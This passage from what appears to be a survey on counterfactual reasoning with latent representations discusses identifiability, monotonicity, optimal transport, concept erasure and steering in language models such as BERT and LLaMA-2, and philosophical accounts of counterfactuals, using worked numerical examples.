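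Such pairs are third-level data, as *Interventional Causal Representation Learning* (2022) notes. *Causal Triplet* (2023) points out that earlier work often assumes both images in a pair share the same noise. A simulator can guarantee this, but a second photograph of a real person may differ in lighting and expression. Sometimes a second observation is impossible. Komanduri and colleagues give the example of cells that biologists can measure under only one intervention each.

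### When does the unknown scale matter for an edit?

We can't tell how large an edit to make to a coordinate if we don't know its scale. Suppose the coordinate for age A is c = A³. Adding 19 to c raises A to 3 if it starts at 2, but to 4.36 if it starts at 4. Von Kügelgen and colleagues accept that, for this reason, their learned code cannot predict the exact outcome of an intervention, but they prove that it preserves a measure of how strongly each factor influences another.

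Buchholz and colleagues recover a linear scale, so equal steps along the coordinate change age by equal amounts. Two photographs of people whose ages we know would then be enough to calibrate it. Calibrating a nonlinear scale requires known ages across the whole range.

The scale doesn't matter if the antecedent's value comes from another image. To evaluate "had this person been as old as that one", we copy the second person's coordinate to the first. If c = 64 for a person with A = 4, copying 64 sets the first person's A to 4, whatever function relates c to A.

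Even when the factors, graph and scale are correct, the data may not determine the counterfactual. Suppose that greyness H is 0.5A + U up to A = 3 and 0.5A − U above it, instead of 0.5A + U throughout. As with the reversed noise in Alice's case, neither observational data nor any perfect intervention on age or greyness would distinguish the two models. But under the new model, the observed person, with U = 2, would have H = 0 at A = 4, and their image would be (4, 4) instead of (8, 0).

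### What if every factor of interest has a label?

Pan and Bareinboim study the second problem with what they call an augmented SCM. It starts with an ordinary SCM for labelled factors V, such as age, gender and grey hair. It then adds an image,

I = f_I(V, U_I),

where U_I is further noise that may be correlated with the noise of the factors. Together, V and U_I produce every unlabelled feature, such as wrinkles or a smile. The labels take finitely many values, and each image determines its own labels exactly, so nobody has to guess whether the hair is grey. The counterfactual query is the joint distribution of the image and the image that would have existed if some of the labelled factors had been different.

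They prove two negative results. The first, which applies the causal hierarchy theorem to images, is that observational data almost never determine the distribution of counterfactual images. Perfectly reproducing the joint distribution of images and labels is therefore no evidence that a generator edits images correctly. The second, their Theorem 3.4, is that the counterfactual distribution remains undetermined even when we also know the causal diagram, which shows the arrows and where hidden common causes may exist, but not the equations.

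Their face example shows how much the answer can vary. In the example's population, 40% of old people and 20% of young people have grey hair. We see a young man without grey hair and ask how likely he would be to have grey hair if he were old.

Three models fit the data equally well:

- In the model that Pan and Bareinboim treat as the truth, two independent background factors control hair colour. U₁ determines whether a person's hair is grey if they are old, and is 1 with probability 0.4. U₂ does the same if they are young, and is 1 with probability 0.2. The man's hair tells us that U₂ = 0 but nothing about U₁, so the answer is 0.4.
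- In another model, hair colour depends on the background factor behind age and not on age itself. Without an intervention the two always match, so the data are the same. Setting the man's age to "old" leaves the background factor unchanged, and the answer is 0.
- In the last model, anyone with U₂ = 1 has grey hair at any age, and U₁ = 1 gives grey hair only to the old. The probability that U₁ = 1 is now 0.25. Among the old, the share with grey hair is 1 − 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.4, as required. Since this man has U₂ = 0, the answer is 0.25.

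The causal diagram rules out the answer 0, because the diagram contains an arrow from age to hair. An experiment that made everyone old could also rule it out, because 40% of people would then have grey hair in the other two models, compared with 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 32% in the model without the arrow. But the models that give 0.4 and 0.25 have the same causal diagram and predict the same result for every intervention on the labelled factors, so neither the diagram nor an experiment on those factors can distinguish them.

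Unlabelled features can be even less constrained. Suppose a fair coin U_S determines whether people smile in photographs. In one model, people smile if U_S = 1, whatever their age. In another, this rule holds for old people and the opposite rule holds for young people. In both models, half of each age group smiles. But making a serious young man older leaves him serious in the first model and always makes him smile in the second. These are the two coin models again, with age as the treatment. The causal diagram allows both because it allows age to influence unlabelled features.

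### How far the diagram and data narrow the answer

For grey hair, we can work out the full range of possible answers. According to the diagram, age and hair colour have no common cause, so the rate of grey hair among old people is the rate young people would have if they were old. Among young men, 80% have no grey hair, and 40% would have grey hair if they were old. We want to know what share of young men belong to both groups.

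Together they add up to 120%, so at least 20% of the men must belong to both. The overlap cannot exceed 40%, the size of the smaller group. We have already seen that this man has no grey hair, so we divide by 0.8:

0.2/0.8 = 0.25 and 0.4/0.8 = 0.5.

The answer therefore lies between 0.25 and 0.5. At the lower end, everyone who would be grey when young would also be grey when old. At the upper end, nobody who would be grey when young would be grey when old. That is strange, and it also happens to some extent in the model that gives 0.4, where 0.2 × 0.6 = 12% of the population would be grey when young but not when old. For real hair, 0.25 seems much more plausible, but that judgement comes from what we know about hair and not from the photographs.

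### Settling for a range and a few features

Since the data cannot determine the exact distribution, Pan and Bareinboim relax the task in two ways. The user chooses a set of labelled features, and the system's answers for those features need only fall within the bounds that the data and diagram allow. A generator that meets this condition and reproduces the observational data is *counterfactually consistent* for those features.

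If the user cares only about gender and age, editing an image of a young man to make him old must always produce an old man, because age doesn't affect gender. If the user also cares about grey hair, between 25% and 50% of the edited images must have it. A method that changes only age fails because it gives none of these men grey hair.

Pan and Bareinboim prove that any augmented SCM that matches the diagram and the observational data is consistent in this sense. This follows almost directly from their definition of the bounds as the lowest and highest answers that any such model gives. The theorem is still useful because it replaces agreement with the true counterfactual, which nobody can check, with two conditions that a designer can build into a network or train it to satisfy.

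They tested such a network on coloured digits, some with a blue bar across the top. In one version, digit and colour are correlated but neither affects the other, and larger digits are less likely to have a bar. Changing a red 3 with a bar into a 6 should therefore leave it red and remove the bar with probability at least 0.66. Across four training runs, their system always stayed within the bounds, and none of the three comparison methods did. One of these methods kept both the colour and the bar, but it succeeded at removing the bar from a green 1, because the bar has no effect on the digit or its colour.

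The guarantee covers only labelled features, so a consistent system could change much that people expect an edited photograph to preserve, such as the man's smile, his background or the shape of his face. One consistent system can also give grey hair to 25% of a group of men while another gives it to 50% of the same group. Pan and Bareinboim (2025) try to combine causal editing with large text-to-image models, because existing causal methods scale poorly and often need labelled data. Larger models may produce better images, but the ambiguity that Theorem 3.4 describes does not depend on model size.

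### Monotone mechanisms

To get a single answer, we have to restrict the equations. In the face example, assuming monotonicity is enough, which here means that anyone who would be grey when young would also be grey when old. The answer is then exactly 0.25.

*Counterfactual Identifiability of Bijective Causal Models* (Nasr-Esfahany, Alizadeh and Shah, 2023) proves a similar result for variables such as a continuous measure of greyness. It assumes that the equation is *bijective*, meaning that once we fix a variable's causes, each value of the noise gives a different value of the variable, and every value of the variable comes from some value of the noise. Additive noise is a special case. Observational data determine the counterfactual if the noise is a single number that is independent of the causes, and the variable either always rises or always falls as the noise increases.

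The proof works by matching ranks. The observed person has A = 2 and H = 3. At A = 2, greyness has mean 1 and standard deviation 1, so this person is two standard deviations above the mean, greyer than 97.7% of people their age. If greyness always rises with the noise, they must have the same rank at any other age. At A = 4 the mean is 2, and the value at that rank is 4. The counterfactual image is therefore (8, 0), which we found without learning the equation or the scale of U. The model that reverses the noise above A = 3 violates the assumption, because greyness then falls as U rises.

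Bijectivity doesn't suit yes-or-no labels. If the noise could take only two values, one for grey and one for not grey, the share of people with grey hair could not rise from 20% to 40% with age. Such labels need more noise values than outcomes, so the face example needed the weaker form of monotonicity.

Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues also specify how much of the noise a model has to get right. Two bijective models give the same counterfactuals if and only if a single invertible function converts one model's noise into the other's at every setting of the causes. For example, a model could use U³ in place of U, because abduction and prediction would both use the new scale and the change would cancel. It could not replace U with −U only when A is above 3, because the conversion would then depend on A. *Exogenous Isomorphism for Counterfactual Identifiability* (2025) extends the idea to whole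 SCMs and shows that recovering the noise up to a suitable change of coordinates determines every counterfactual.

These results also apply to some cases with hidden common causes. Suppose a measured variable Z accounts for all the dependence between a variable's causes and its noise. If Z influences the noise strongly enough, bijectivity alone determines the counterfactual, even when the noise and the outcome are vectors. In one test, the noise was the pair of lengths that defines an ellipse, the cause was an angle, and the outcome was a point on the ellipse. The task was to draw the whole ellipse from one point. Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues' method had an average error of 1%, compared with more than 6,500% for two networks that did not use the causal structure.

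Another of their tests involved video streaming. The software chooses a video quality, the network's unobserved capacity is the noise, and the outcome is the download speed. Monotonicity is physically justified here because more capacity means a faster download at any given quality. Using data with randomly chosen quality settings, their method predicted the speed under a different setting with 4.1% of the squared error of a standard simulator, which assumes that quality doesn't affect speed.

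### From a single number to a whole image

Ranks don't carry over directly to images, because there is no obvious order in which to rank vectors. Bijectivity is also too weak to determine the counterfactual, even without hidden common causes. Suppose that two independent standard normal variables control the lighting and the tilt of the head in a photograph. One model keeps both values when age changes. Another swaps the two values for old people, so that a brightly lit young face with an upright head becomes an old face with a tilted head and ordinary lighting. Both models are bijective and produce the same distribution of photographs at every age, but they give different counterfactuals.

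The optimal-transport rule of De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues requires the noise to move the smallest possible average squared distance, so it excludes the swap. In our example, that distance is 0 if lighting and tilt are left alone and 4 if they are swapped.

The chosen map T is also monotone in a sense that applies to vectors: for any two noise values u and v,

(T(u) − T(v)) · (u − v) ≥ 0.

The swap violates this inequality. For u = (1, 0) and v = (0, 1), the differences are (−1, 1) and (1, −1), and their dot product is −2. The inequality alone isn't enough, since rotating the noise by 45° also satisfies it. The least-distance rule excludes that rotation because it moves the noise further than necessary.

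Under technical conditions, exactly one such map exists for given distributions of images and noise. One condition is that the possible images form a convex region, meaning the average of any two possible images must also be possible. Real photographs don't satisfy this, because the average of two faces looks like a double exposure. De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues suggest adding a little random noise to the images, which gives them a smooth distribution but doesn't make a double exposure a plausible photograph.

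The noise distribution is itself a choice. For a single number, this choice makes no difference because only ranks matter. For vectors, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that it makes the counterfactual indeterminate, and their main theorem uses uniform noise. We can see the effect with two normally distributed image features with mean zero. Among the young, they are independent, with variances 4 and 1. Among the old, both have variance 5 and their covariance is 4.

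Consider a young person whose features are (2, 0). If the noise consists of two independent standard normal variables, the least-distance maps for the two age groups multiply it by

| Age group | First feature | Second feature |
|---|---|---|
| Young | 2u₁ | u₂ |
| Old | 2u₁ + u₂ | u₁ + 2u₂ |

Abduction gives u = (1, 0), and the person's features in old age would be (2, 1). If the noise instead has the same distribution as the features of the young, the map for the young changes nothing, and the least-distance map for the old turns (2, 0) into about (2.14, 1.32). Each version reproduces both age groups exactly. The theorem gives a unique answer because the researcher fixes the noise distribution and the least-distance rule in advance. It doesn't show that ageing follows that rule.

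De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues also ran the ellipse test with randomly chosen angles, and so without the variable Z. Their network had an error of 0.76%, compared with 607% for an earlier network. In chest X-rays, where nobody knows the true counterfactuals, the optimal-transport version did better than their ordinary flow model on edits to race but worse on edits to disease. They suggest that hidden common causes or a poor approximation of the transport might explain this, but the results do not distinguish between the two.

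### How far can anyone check these assumptions?

A good fit to the data is no evidence for monotonicity or for the least-distance rule, because models that violate them can fit equally well. Tests of the edited images can also fail to distinguish these models. The model that swaps lighting and tilt returns the original picture when we keep the age the same, shows the requested age when we change it, and restores the original when we reverse the edit. De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues warn that good scores on such tests do not establish that the data determine the counterfactual.

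Researchers can sometimes discover that the data don't determine a counterfactual. According to *Counterfactual (Non-)identifiability of Learned Structural Causal Models* (2023), the data determine a trained bijective model's counterfactuals only if all such models that fit the data recover the same noise, apart from an invertible change that doesn't depend on the causes. We could therefore train several models that fit equally well and compare their counterfactuals. If they disagree, the data and the shared assumptions don't determine the answer. Agreement doesn't prove that they do, because the training method may favour one of several possible solutions.

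Other assumptions depend on how researchers collected the data. Random assignment makes the noise independent of the treatment, as with the video quality settings, but this independence isn't guaranteed for photographs from the internet. Researchers have to justify monotonicity from knowledge of the mechanism. *Counterfactual identifiability beyond global monotonicity* (2026) looks for weaker conditions, with robots as one application, but still requires two models to describe the same background circumstances, up to a change of coordinates. In November 2026, Vishnubhatla and colleagues still cited strict monotonicity as the condition for the case without hidden common causes.

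Pearl proposes observing the same people repeatedly to study aspirin. This method also suits ageing, because young people become old. If the background factors behind hair colour are stable, we could follow young men without grey hair and count how many turn grey. The model with lasting grey hair predicts 25%, and the model with two independent factors predicts 40%. The same records could show whether people who are unusually grey for their age at forty are still unusually grey at sixty-five.

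## What do edits to text representations say about the text?

An edit to a text's representation can show how the text would have read, or how a classifier would have labelled it, if some concept had a different value. It does so only if it changes everything that the different value would have changed in the text, and nothing else. In *CausaLM*, Feder, Oved and colleagues (2020) want to compare a text with what it would have been without some concept, such as a particular politician. Such texts are hard to write automatically, so they edit the representation instead. Other researchers switch a concept such as gender to its other value, and some then decode the result into a new text.

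### Two counterfactuals for one biography

Suppose we have a short biography of a man and ask how it would read if he had been a woman. We could change only "he" to "she", or we could also account for how gender influences the person's life. In *LIBERTy*, Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) build a model of job applications in which gender affects an applicant's rating only through factors such as education and work experience. In a model like this, changing the gender can change much of the text.

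Some invented numbers will help to tell these apart. Let Z be 0 for a man and 1 for a woman, and suppose that half of the biographies are of women. The representation of a biography is a pair (P, T), where P is 0 for "he" and 1 for "she", and T is the number of technical terms:

P = Z and T = 5 − 2Z + U.

U covers everything else that affects a person's career and is independent of gender. This man's biography is (0, 6), so U = 1. Changing only the pronouns gives (1, 6), which is the counterfactual for "had this person been a woman with the same career". Changing the career as well gives T = 5 − 2 + 1 = 4, so the biography becomes (1, 4), which is the counterfactual for "had this person been a woman".

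Researchers disagree about whether edits to the text or edits to its representation should be the standard. Lemberger and Saillenfest (2024), in *Explaining Text Classifiers with Counterfactual Representations*, compare their representation edits with pronoun-swapped biographies, but call the swapped texts flawed because other features that correlate with gender stay the same. Saillenfest (2026), in *MUtE*, uses the same kind of swap as the ground truth.

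### Erasing a concept

Concept erasure removes the information about a concept from a representation. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) use it to test which grammatical properties the language model BERT uses to predict words. They train a linear classifier to predict a property from BERT's vectors, delete the direction the classifier uses, and repeat until no such classifier does better than guessing the most common label. They then check how often BERT still predicts the right word. As a control, they delete the same number of random directions.

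| Property erased | Directions deleted | Classifier's accuracy before erasure | BERT's accuracy before | After erasure | After random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical role | 738 | 76.0% | 94.1% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech (12 classes) | 264 | 92.3% | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 133 | 93.5% | 94.0% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1% | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |

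A classifier can detect the start of a phrase from BERT's representations with 85% accuracy, but BERT predicts words just as well without that information. So a representation can contain information that later computation doesn't use. Erasing part of speech does reduce BERT's accuracy, which recovered fully when Elazar and colleagues gave the labels back and retrained the final step. For grammatical role, accuracy recovered only to 73.8%, which suggests that the erasure had removed other information too, as might be expected when it deleted 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions.

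Within the network model, these results show how BERT's prediction would have changed if its last step had lacked this information. They don't show what would happen with a different sentence, because every word in a sentence has some part of speech, and so no sentence could contain the word without one.

Gender has the same problem. LEACE, a later method, removes all the information a linear classifier could use while changing the vectors as little as possible. In our example, the average man is (0, 5) and the average woman is (1, 3), and LEACE moves every biography halfway towards the other group. The man's biography becomes (0.5, 5). No pronoun has the value 0.5, so this is neither of the two counterfactuals. If a classifier's score depended on T alone, erasure would change the score by 1, while changing the gender would change it by 2 or 0, depending on which counterfactual we meant.

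Feder and colleagues explicitly distinguish removing a concept from changing its value. They train a second copy of BERT to "forget" one concept while retaining others that might be confused with it. For example, the copy forgets the use of adjectives but retains which politician is being discussed. They then measure the difference between a classifier's average output with the ordinary copy and with the second copy. This makes sense for adjectives, because people can write without them, but Feder and colleagues also apply it to gender and race.

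Toker and colleagues tried LEACE only on posts about medical symptoms, because a symptom can be absent. But a post that gives no clue about headaches still differs from one whose writer reports having none. Erasure seems better suited to testing whether a network needs a variable, the narrower purpose that *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables* (2026) assigns to it. Instead of erasing the variable, that paper moves a representation to a chosen value of it and checks whether the output changes as predicted.

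### Moving a representation to the other class

Swapping one value of a feature for another at least sets the feature to a value that a text could have. *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations* (2021) splits a language model's vector for a word into a part that predicts whether the word is inside a relative clause and a part that doesn't. It keeps the second part and sets the first to "inside" or "outside". If the model's word predictions then change as English grammar requires, the model uses the relative-clause information in a way consistent with grammar.

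Lemberger and Saillenfest apply a similar split to the representations of whole texts. They write a representation as x = (x^∥, x^⊥), where x^⊥ is the part from which no linear classifier can predict the concept. They keep x^⊥ and replace x^∥ with the value that a linear regression, fitted to texts of the target class, predicts from x^⊥. They argue that the result is a counterfactual in Pearl's sense.

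In the biography example, 2P + T averages 5 for both men and women, so it can serve as x^⊥. Its value for this man is 6. A woman has that value only when T = 4, so the edited representation is (1, 4), which is the counterfactual in which the life changes too.

In their SCM, the concept Z causes x^∥. Each value of Z has a separate noise value for x^∥, so anything unusual about x^∥ in the original text is no help in predicting x^∥ in the counterfactual one. Their edit gives the average over the possible counterfactual values. They reject a single shared noise value because it would rigidly link a text to its counterfactual, and nothing about how people write texts justifies that link. They may be right, but using separate noise values is also an assumption that we cannot test from the texts, as with Alice's noise at different doses.

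By contrast, Saillenfest's 2026 method, MUtE, carries each text's position in its own group over to the other group. For a single number, it matches ranks. If U has a standard deviation of 1, this man's 6 technical terms put him one standard deviation above the average man. MUtE records this as an erased value of 1, which is exactly U, then finds the woman's value at the same rank, 4. Erasure here serves as abduction because it produces the part of the text that gender does not explain, which we can then combine with either gender. For vectors, where ranks don't determine the match, Saillenfest favours shifts along the line between the group averages.

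All of these swaps depend on an assumption about why men's and women's biographies differ. Suppose gender had no effect on careers, but the website took its men from engineering firms and its women from schools. The biographies could be identical to those in our example, and every method above would still produce (1, 4), but the right answer to both counterfactual questions would be (1, 6). A swap learned from group differences therefore approximates the counterfactual with a changed life only to the extent that gender caused those differences.

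### Turning the edited vector back into text

An edited vector is hard to inspect, so Avitan, Cotterell and colleagues (2024), in *Intervention Lens*, turn it back into words. They work with short online biographies and proceed as follows:

1. An encoder turns the biography into a single vector.
2. One of three edits changes the vector. LEACE erases gender. MiMiC gives one gender's vectors the mean and covariance of the other's, with as little movement as possible. MiMiC+ pushes the result further in the same direction.
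3. An inversion network guesses a text for the edited vector. It encodes its guess, compares the two vectors, and uses the difference to revise the text, repeating this several times.

One of the original texts describes Barry Wax, a Florida lawyer whom the publication Super Lawyers selected for 2017–2018. After MiMiC, the text is about "Ms. Wax", whose peers selected her in 2016 and whose practice includes employment, real estate, bankruptcy and family law. After MiMiC+, "Ms. Barry" works in "all areas of family law", including child custody. After LEACE, which is meant to remove gender, the text still contains "Barry" and "his practice".

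Changing only the pronouns would have left the dates and areas of law unchanged. If gender had shaped this lawyer's career, a move into family law might belong in the counterfactual, but the new date surely would not. Avitan and colleagues acknowledge that the inversion network introduces changes of its own, particularly to numbers and places, and that they cannot fully separate these from the effects of the edit.

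Human readers agreed that the swaps usually worked. After MiMiC, they identified the subject as male in 82% of women's biographies and as female in 86% of men's. Erasure rarely produced gender-neutral texts. When Avitan and colleagues applied LEACE to women's biographies, readers took 66% of them to be about men, up from 11%, and found the gender unclear in only 8%. The edited vector may no longer indicate either gender, but the inversion network still turns it into a biography, and biographies usually contain gendered pronouns.

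To see what else changed, Avitan and colleagues compared word frequencies in the edited texts with those in texts the network had decoded without an edit, which removes the average effect of inversion. When MiMiC changed men's biographies to female, "maternal" and "domestic" became more common, "hardware" and "enterprise" became less common, and doctors' titles often changed from "Dr." to "Ms". In the other direction, "developer" became more common. The edit therefore changes much more than pronouns, which brings it closer to the second counterfactual. But the word counts reflect whatever distinguished men from women in these biographies, including stereotypes and accidents of collection. Avitan and colleagues call for tests on synthetic texts, where the true causes are known.

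Saillenfest decoded edited representations of 628 biographies, each shorter than 32 tokens, and compared the resulting text with pronoun-swapped versions of the biographies. The comparison used BLEU, which measures overlap in wording on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Source of the decoded text | Gendered words that match the target | BLEU against the pronoun-swapped text |
|---|---|---|
| Encoding of the pronoun-swapped text itself | 98% | 78.7 |
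| Adding the difference between group averages | 46% | 61.0 |
| Linear optimal transport | 65% | 60.5 |
| MUtE | 85% | 32.9 |

In the first row, inversion alone lowers overlap by about 21 points. The two linear edits often change too little, as in "He received her BA". Saillenfest attributes their high overlap to this, since a text that barely changes will resemble its pronoun-swapped version. But that doesn't explain MUtE's low overlap. In the same mathematician's biography, MUtE gets every pronoun right but moves Mercyhurst College from Pennsylvania to South Carolina. Neither counterfactual includes that change, because a person's gender has no effect on where a college is.

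These decoded texts also don't show what a language model would have written in the same run. To work that out, Ravfogel and colleagues had to recover the sampling noise.

### Directions defined by pairs of words

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, start with individual words. A language model turns a context x into a vector λ(x), gives each possible next word y a vector γ(y), and makes the probability of y proportional to exp(λ(x) · γ(y)). They define a concept W as a latent variable that is caused by the context and causes the output word. For example, "king" and "queen" are the outputs under two values of W, with everything else the same. W has a linear representation if all such pairs differ in the same direction, so that γ("queen") − γ("king") is parallel to γ("woman") − γ("man").

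This definition leads directly to a link with probing. Given that the next word is "king" or "queen", the log odds of "queen" are

λ(x) · (γ("queen") − γ("king")),

so the direction that separates the words also serves as a linear classifier for contexts.

Steering requires another step, because adding the same direction to λ(x) might affect other concepts. Suppose the vectors are (0, 0) for "king", (1, 0) for "queen", (1, 1) for "roi" and (2, 1) for "reine". The direction for "female" is then (1, 0) and the direction for "French" is (1, 1). Adding (1, 0) to λ(x) raises the log odds of both "queen" over "king" and "roi" over "king" by 1. Adding (1, −1) raises the log odds of "queen" over "king" by 1 and leaves those of "roi" over "king" unchanged.

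Park and colleagues prove that steering with such a corrected direction changes the target concept without changing any concept that is *causally separable* from it. Two concepts are causally separable if every combination of their values gives a well-defined output, as the four words do for gender and French. English-to-French and English-to-Russian are not separable, because a word cannot be switched to both languages at once. They find the corrected direction by multiplying the word direction by the inverse of the covariance matrix of the word vectors. In our example this gives (4, −4), the same direction as (1, −1). The multiplication amounts to choosing a *causal inner product*, a measure of angle under which separable concepts are perpendicular. The theorem connects word pairs, classifiers and steering.

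"The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models" found approximate directions for 26 of 27 concepts in LLaMA-2. Steering the model towards "female" changed its most likely next word after "Long live the" from "king" to "queen".

The counterfactuals in this definition belong to a model of how a context and a concept produce the next word. That model doesn't include a person whose gender could have influenced their career. Being female and being an engineer are causally separable in Park and colleagues' sense because "she is an engineer" is an ordinary sentence, even if gender affects who becomes an engineer. Their direction also leaves out correlations that a trained classifier would learn, such as French texts being mostly about men. For a biography, this kind of steering approximates changing only the pronouns, (1, 6).

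The approximation holds for one word at a time. After writing "she", a steered model may describe a different career because of associations it learned in training.

A later paper, *When Language Representations Interact* (2026), applies the framework to several languages and defines separability differently. It requires that an intervention on either concept leave the other's distribution unchanged, so gender and profession are not separable if gender affects careers. The two definitions match when neither concept influences the other, as with gender and language, but they can differ on what a gender edit to a biography should leave unchanged.

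*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, also questions the geometric evidence, reporting that perpendicular directions like those in Park and colleagues' results appear practically everywhere, even where they should not. If so, perpendicular directions are weak evidence that two concepts are separable.

The definition also excludes many concepts. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) points out that no pair of single words defines truthfulness, and that one pair can fit several concepts. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) adds the example of a feature researchers found for the Golden Gate Bridge. Such a feature has no natural opposite to swap in. A researcher can suppress or strengthen it, but would have to say what the text should be about instead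 before asking a counterfactual question.

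## Are there other senses in which a latent edit is a counterfactual?

Philosophers and machine learning researchers also use "counterfactual" in senses that don't involve replacing an equation, and a latent edit that fails Pearl's test may be a counterfactual in one of these senses. Each sense has its own rule for what changes and what stays the same.

### The closest possible world

The philosopher David Lewis analysed counterfactuals by comparing possible worlds, meaning complete ways things could have been. Roughly, "if A were true, C would be true" is true when C is true in all the worlds most similar to ours in which A is true. This explains why adding a condition to the antecedent can make a true counterfactual false. If I had struck this match, it would have lit, because the most similar worlds in which I strike it still have oxygen in the room. But it would not have lit if I had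 struck it in a room without oxygen.

In 1973, Lewis proposed comparing worlds by our ordinary sense of overall similarity. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, Kit Fine objected that this gives the wrong answer about what would have happened if President Nixon had pressed the nuclear button. Most people accept that there would have been a nuclear war, but a world in which he presses the button and a wire fails looks much more like ours than a world with a nuclear war.

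In 1979, Lewis replaced overall similarity with ranked criteria for how close a world is to ours. The most important is avoiding large violations of the laws of nature, followed by keeping as much of history as possible exactly the same, and then avoiding small violations. Approximate similarity in particular facts counts for little or nothing. The closest world where Nixon presses the button therefore shares our past until just before he acts, when a small "miracle" makes him press it, and the usual laws then lead to war.

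An image edit can go wrong in the same way as the first proposal. In the two-number example, the nearest image to (5, −1) with A = 4 is (7, 1). The hair is unchanged in that image, but ageing would have changed it too and produced (8, 0). The 1979 ranking gives (8, 0), because the hair follows the usual laws after the miracle.

Pearl replaces Lewis's miracles with "mini-surgeries" on equations. Lewis's imaging procedure moves the probability of each world where the antecedent is false to the most similar worlds where it is true. According to Pearl, his own three steps are a form of imaging if worlds with the same history count as equally similar, and if the probability is divided among equally similar worlds in proportion to what they had before.

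Pearl's method and Lewis's ranking can disagree about chance events, such as the bet on a coin flip. Pearl's method keeps the coin's actual result, so the other guess would have won, which seems right. Lewis's ranking gives that result little weight because the flip comes after the miracle. Researchers who reuse a language model's sampling noise after an edit follow Pearl on this point.

Lewis's account also allows vaguer antecedents than Pearl's, which must specify exact values. On Lewis's account, "had this person not been young" would mean the smallest departure from the facts, perhaps one where the person is barely too old to be called young. But we don't always mean the smallest departure. Champollion, Ciardelli and Zhang describe a light that is on when two switches are both up or both down. Both are now up. Lewis's account implies that if they were not both up, the light would be off,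 because the most similar worlds change only one switch. Intuitively this is false, because both switches might have been down.

*Counterfactual quantum measurements* (Banerjee, Laverick and Wiseman, 2026) reports the common criticism that Lewis's account lacks a proper measure of closeness. Latent space has a measure of distance, but it need not match Lewis's ranking of possible worlds, so a small latent edit may not reach the closest one.

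### The smallest change that alters a decision

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, use the word for a kind of explanation that a company could give to people affected by automated decisions. For example, a lender might tell an applicant that it refused a loan because their income was £30,000, and that it would have offered the loan at £45,000. To find such an explanation for an input x, they look for the x′ that minimises

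λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′),

where f is the classifier, y′ is the desired output and d is a distance. They increase λ until f(x′) is close enough to y′. Their suggested distance divides the change in each feature by a measure of how much that feature typically varies, then adds up the results.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lender adds an applicant's income to twice their savings, both in thousands of pounds, and requires a total of at least 60. An applicant with an income of 30 and savings of 10 has a total of 50, so they would have needed either 10 more in income or 5 more in savings. If incomes typically vary by 10 and savings by 4, the income change has a distance of 10/10 = 1 and the savings change has a distance of 5/4 = 1.25. The income change is smaller, so the explanation is that the applicant would have got the loan with an income of 40.

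A higher income would probably have increased the applicant's savings too. Suppose that savings are half of income plus noise, which makes this applicant's noise −5. With an income of 35, they would have had savings of 12.5 and a total of exactly 60, so an extra 5 of income would have been enough. The lender's explanation is still true, because it describes how the classifier responds to an income of 40 together with savings of 10, and that response doesn't depend on what causes people's savings.

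Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that they use no causal model and treat features as independent. They defend this partly by pointing out that explanations help people check their data for errors. If the lender had recorded the wrong income, correcting it would leave the recorded savings alone, so independence is the right assumption for checking data. But it is wrong for an applicant deciding whether to look for a better-paid job, because a higher income could also change their savings.

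They tried the method on a small network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their race, previous grades and entrance exam score, and asked what would have to change for a student's predicted grade to be average. Plain Euclidean distance gave meaningless answers, including a race of 0.3 when the only possible values were 0 and 1. With the suggested distance and race restricted to 0 or 1, the explanations for both Black students in the sample changed their race to white and raised their exam score. This shows that the network's predictions depend on race, but not what grades these students would have earned had they been white, because the explanations keep their previous grades the same.

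The same kind of search can produce adversarial perturbations, changes to an image that people barely notice but that alter a classifier's decision. Wachter and colleagues call such a perturbation "a counterfactual by a different name". They suggest that the perturbed images lie slightly outside the space of real images, and warn that a counterfactual world must be possible as well as close to the actual one.

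Searching among latent codes can help because a decoder tends to produce realistic pictures. *Deep Backtracking Counterfactuals for Causally Compliant Explanations* (Kladny, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2023) describes a search for the nearest code whose decoded picture gets the desired classification. Such an edit is a counterfactual explanation of that classifier, whether or not it preserves the person in the picture. Moving a fixed distance along an age direction is not, because it involves no search for the smallest change that alters a decision.

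### Keeping the laws and changing the background

Lewis and Pearl both make the antecedent true by breaking a law locally. A *backtracking* counterfactual keeps every causal law and supposes that the background conditions were different. von Kügelgen, Mohamed and Beckers (2022), in *Backtracking Counterfactuals*, define this for SCMs by adding a *backtracking conditional*, P_B(u* | u), which says how plausible the alternative background u* is for a unit whose actual background is u. The calculation has three steps:

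1. Update the joint distribution P(u)P_B(u* | u) using both what happened and the antecedent.
2. Sum over u, which leaves a distribution for u*.
3. Solve the original, unmodified equations with u*.

Take a model with two variables, X = U_X and Y = X + U_Y. We observe X = 1 and Y = 2, so both noise values are 1. What would X have been if Y had been 3? Pearl's method replaces the equation for Y, and X stays at 1. Backtracking keeps the equation, so U_X + U_Y must equal 3. Many pairs satisfy this, and the backtracking conditional determines which are most plausible. In the table, it is a normal distribution centred on the actual noise:

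| Reading of "had Y been 3" | U_X | U_Y | X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervention | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Backtracking, both noise terms equally changeable | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Backtracking, U_X with three times the variance of U_Y | 1.75 | 1.25 | 1.75 |

The backtracking rows show the most likely values. If the noise terms are standard normal, the average X among all units with Y = 3 is also 1.5, but this is a coincidence. For a unit with X = 0 and Y = 2, backtracking with equal variances gives X = 0.5, while the average among all units with Y = 3 is still 1.5.

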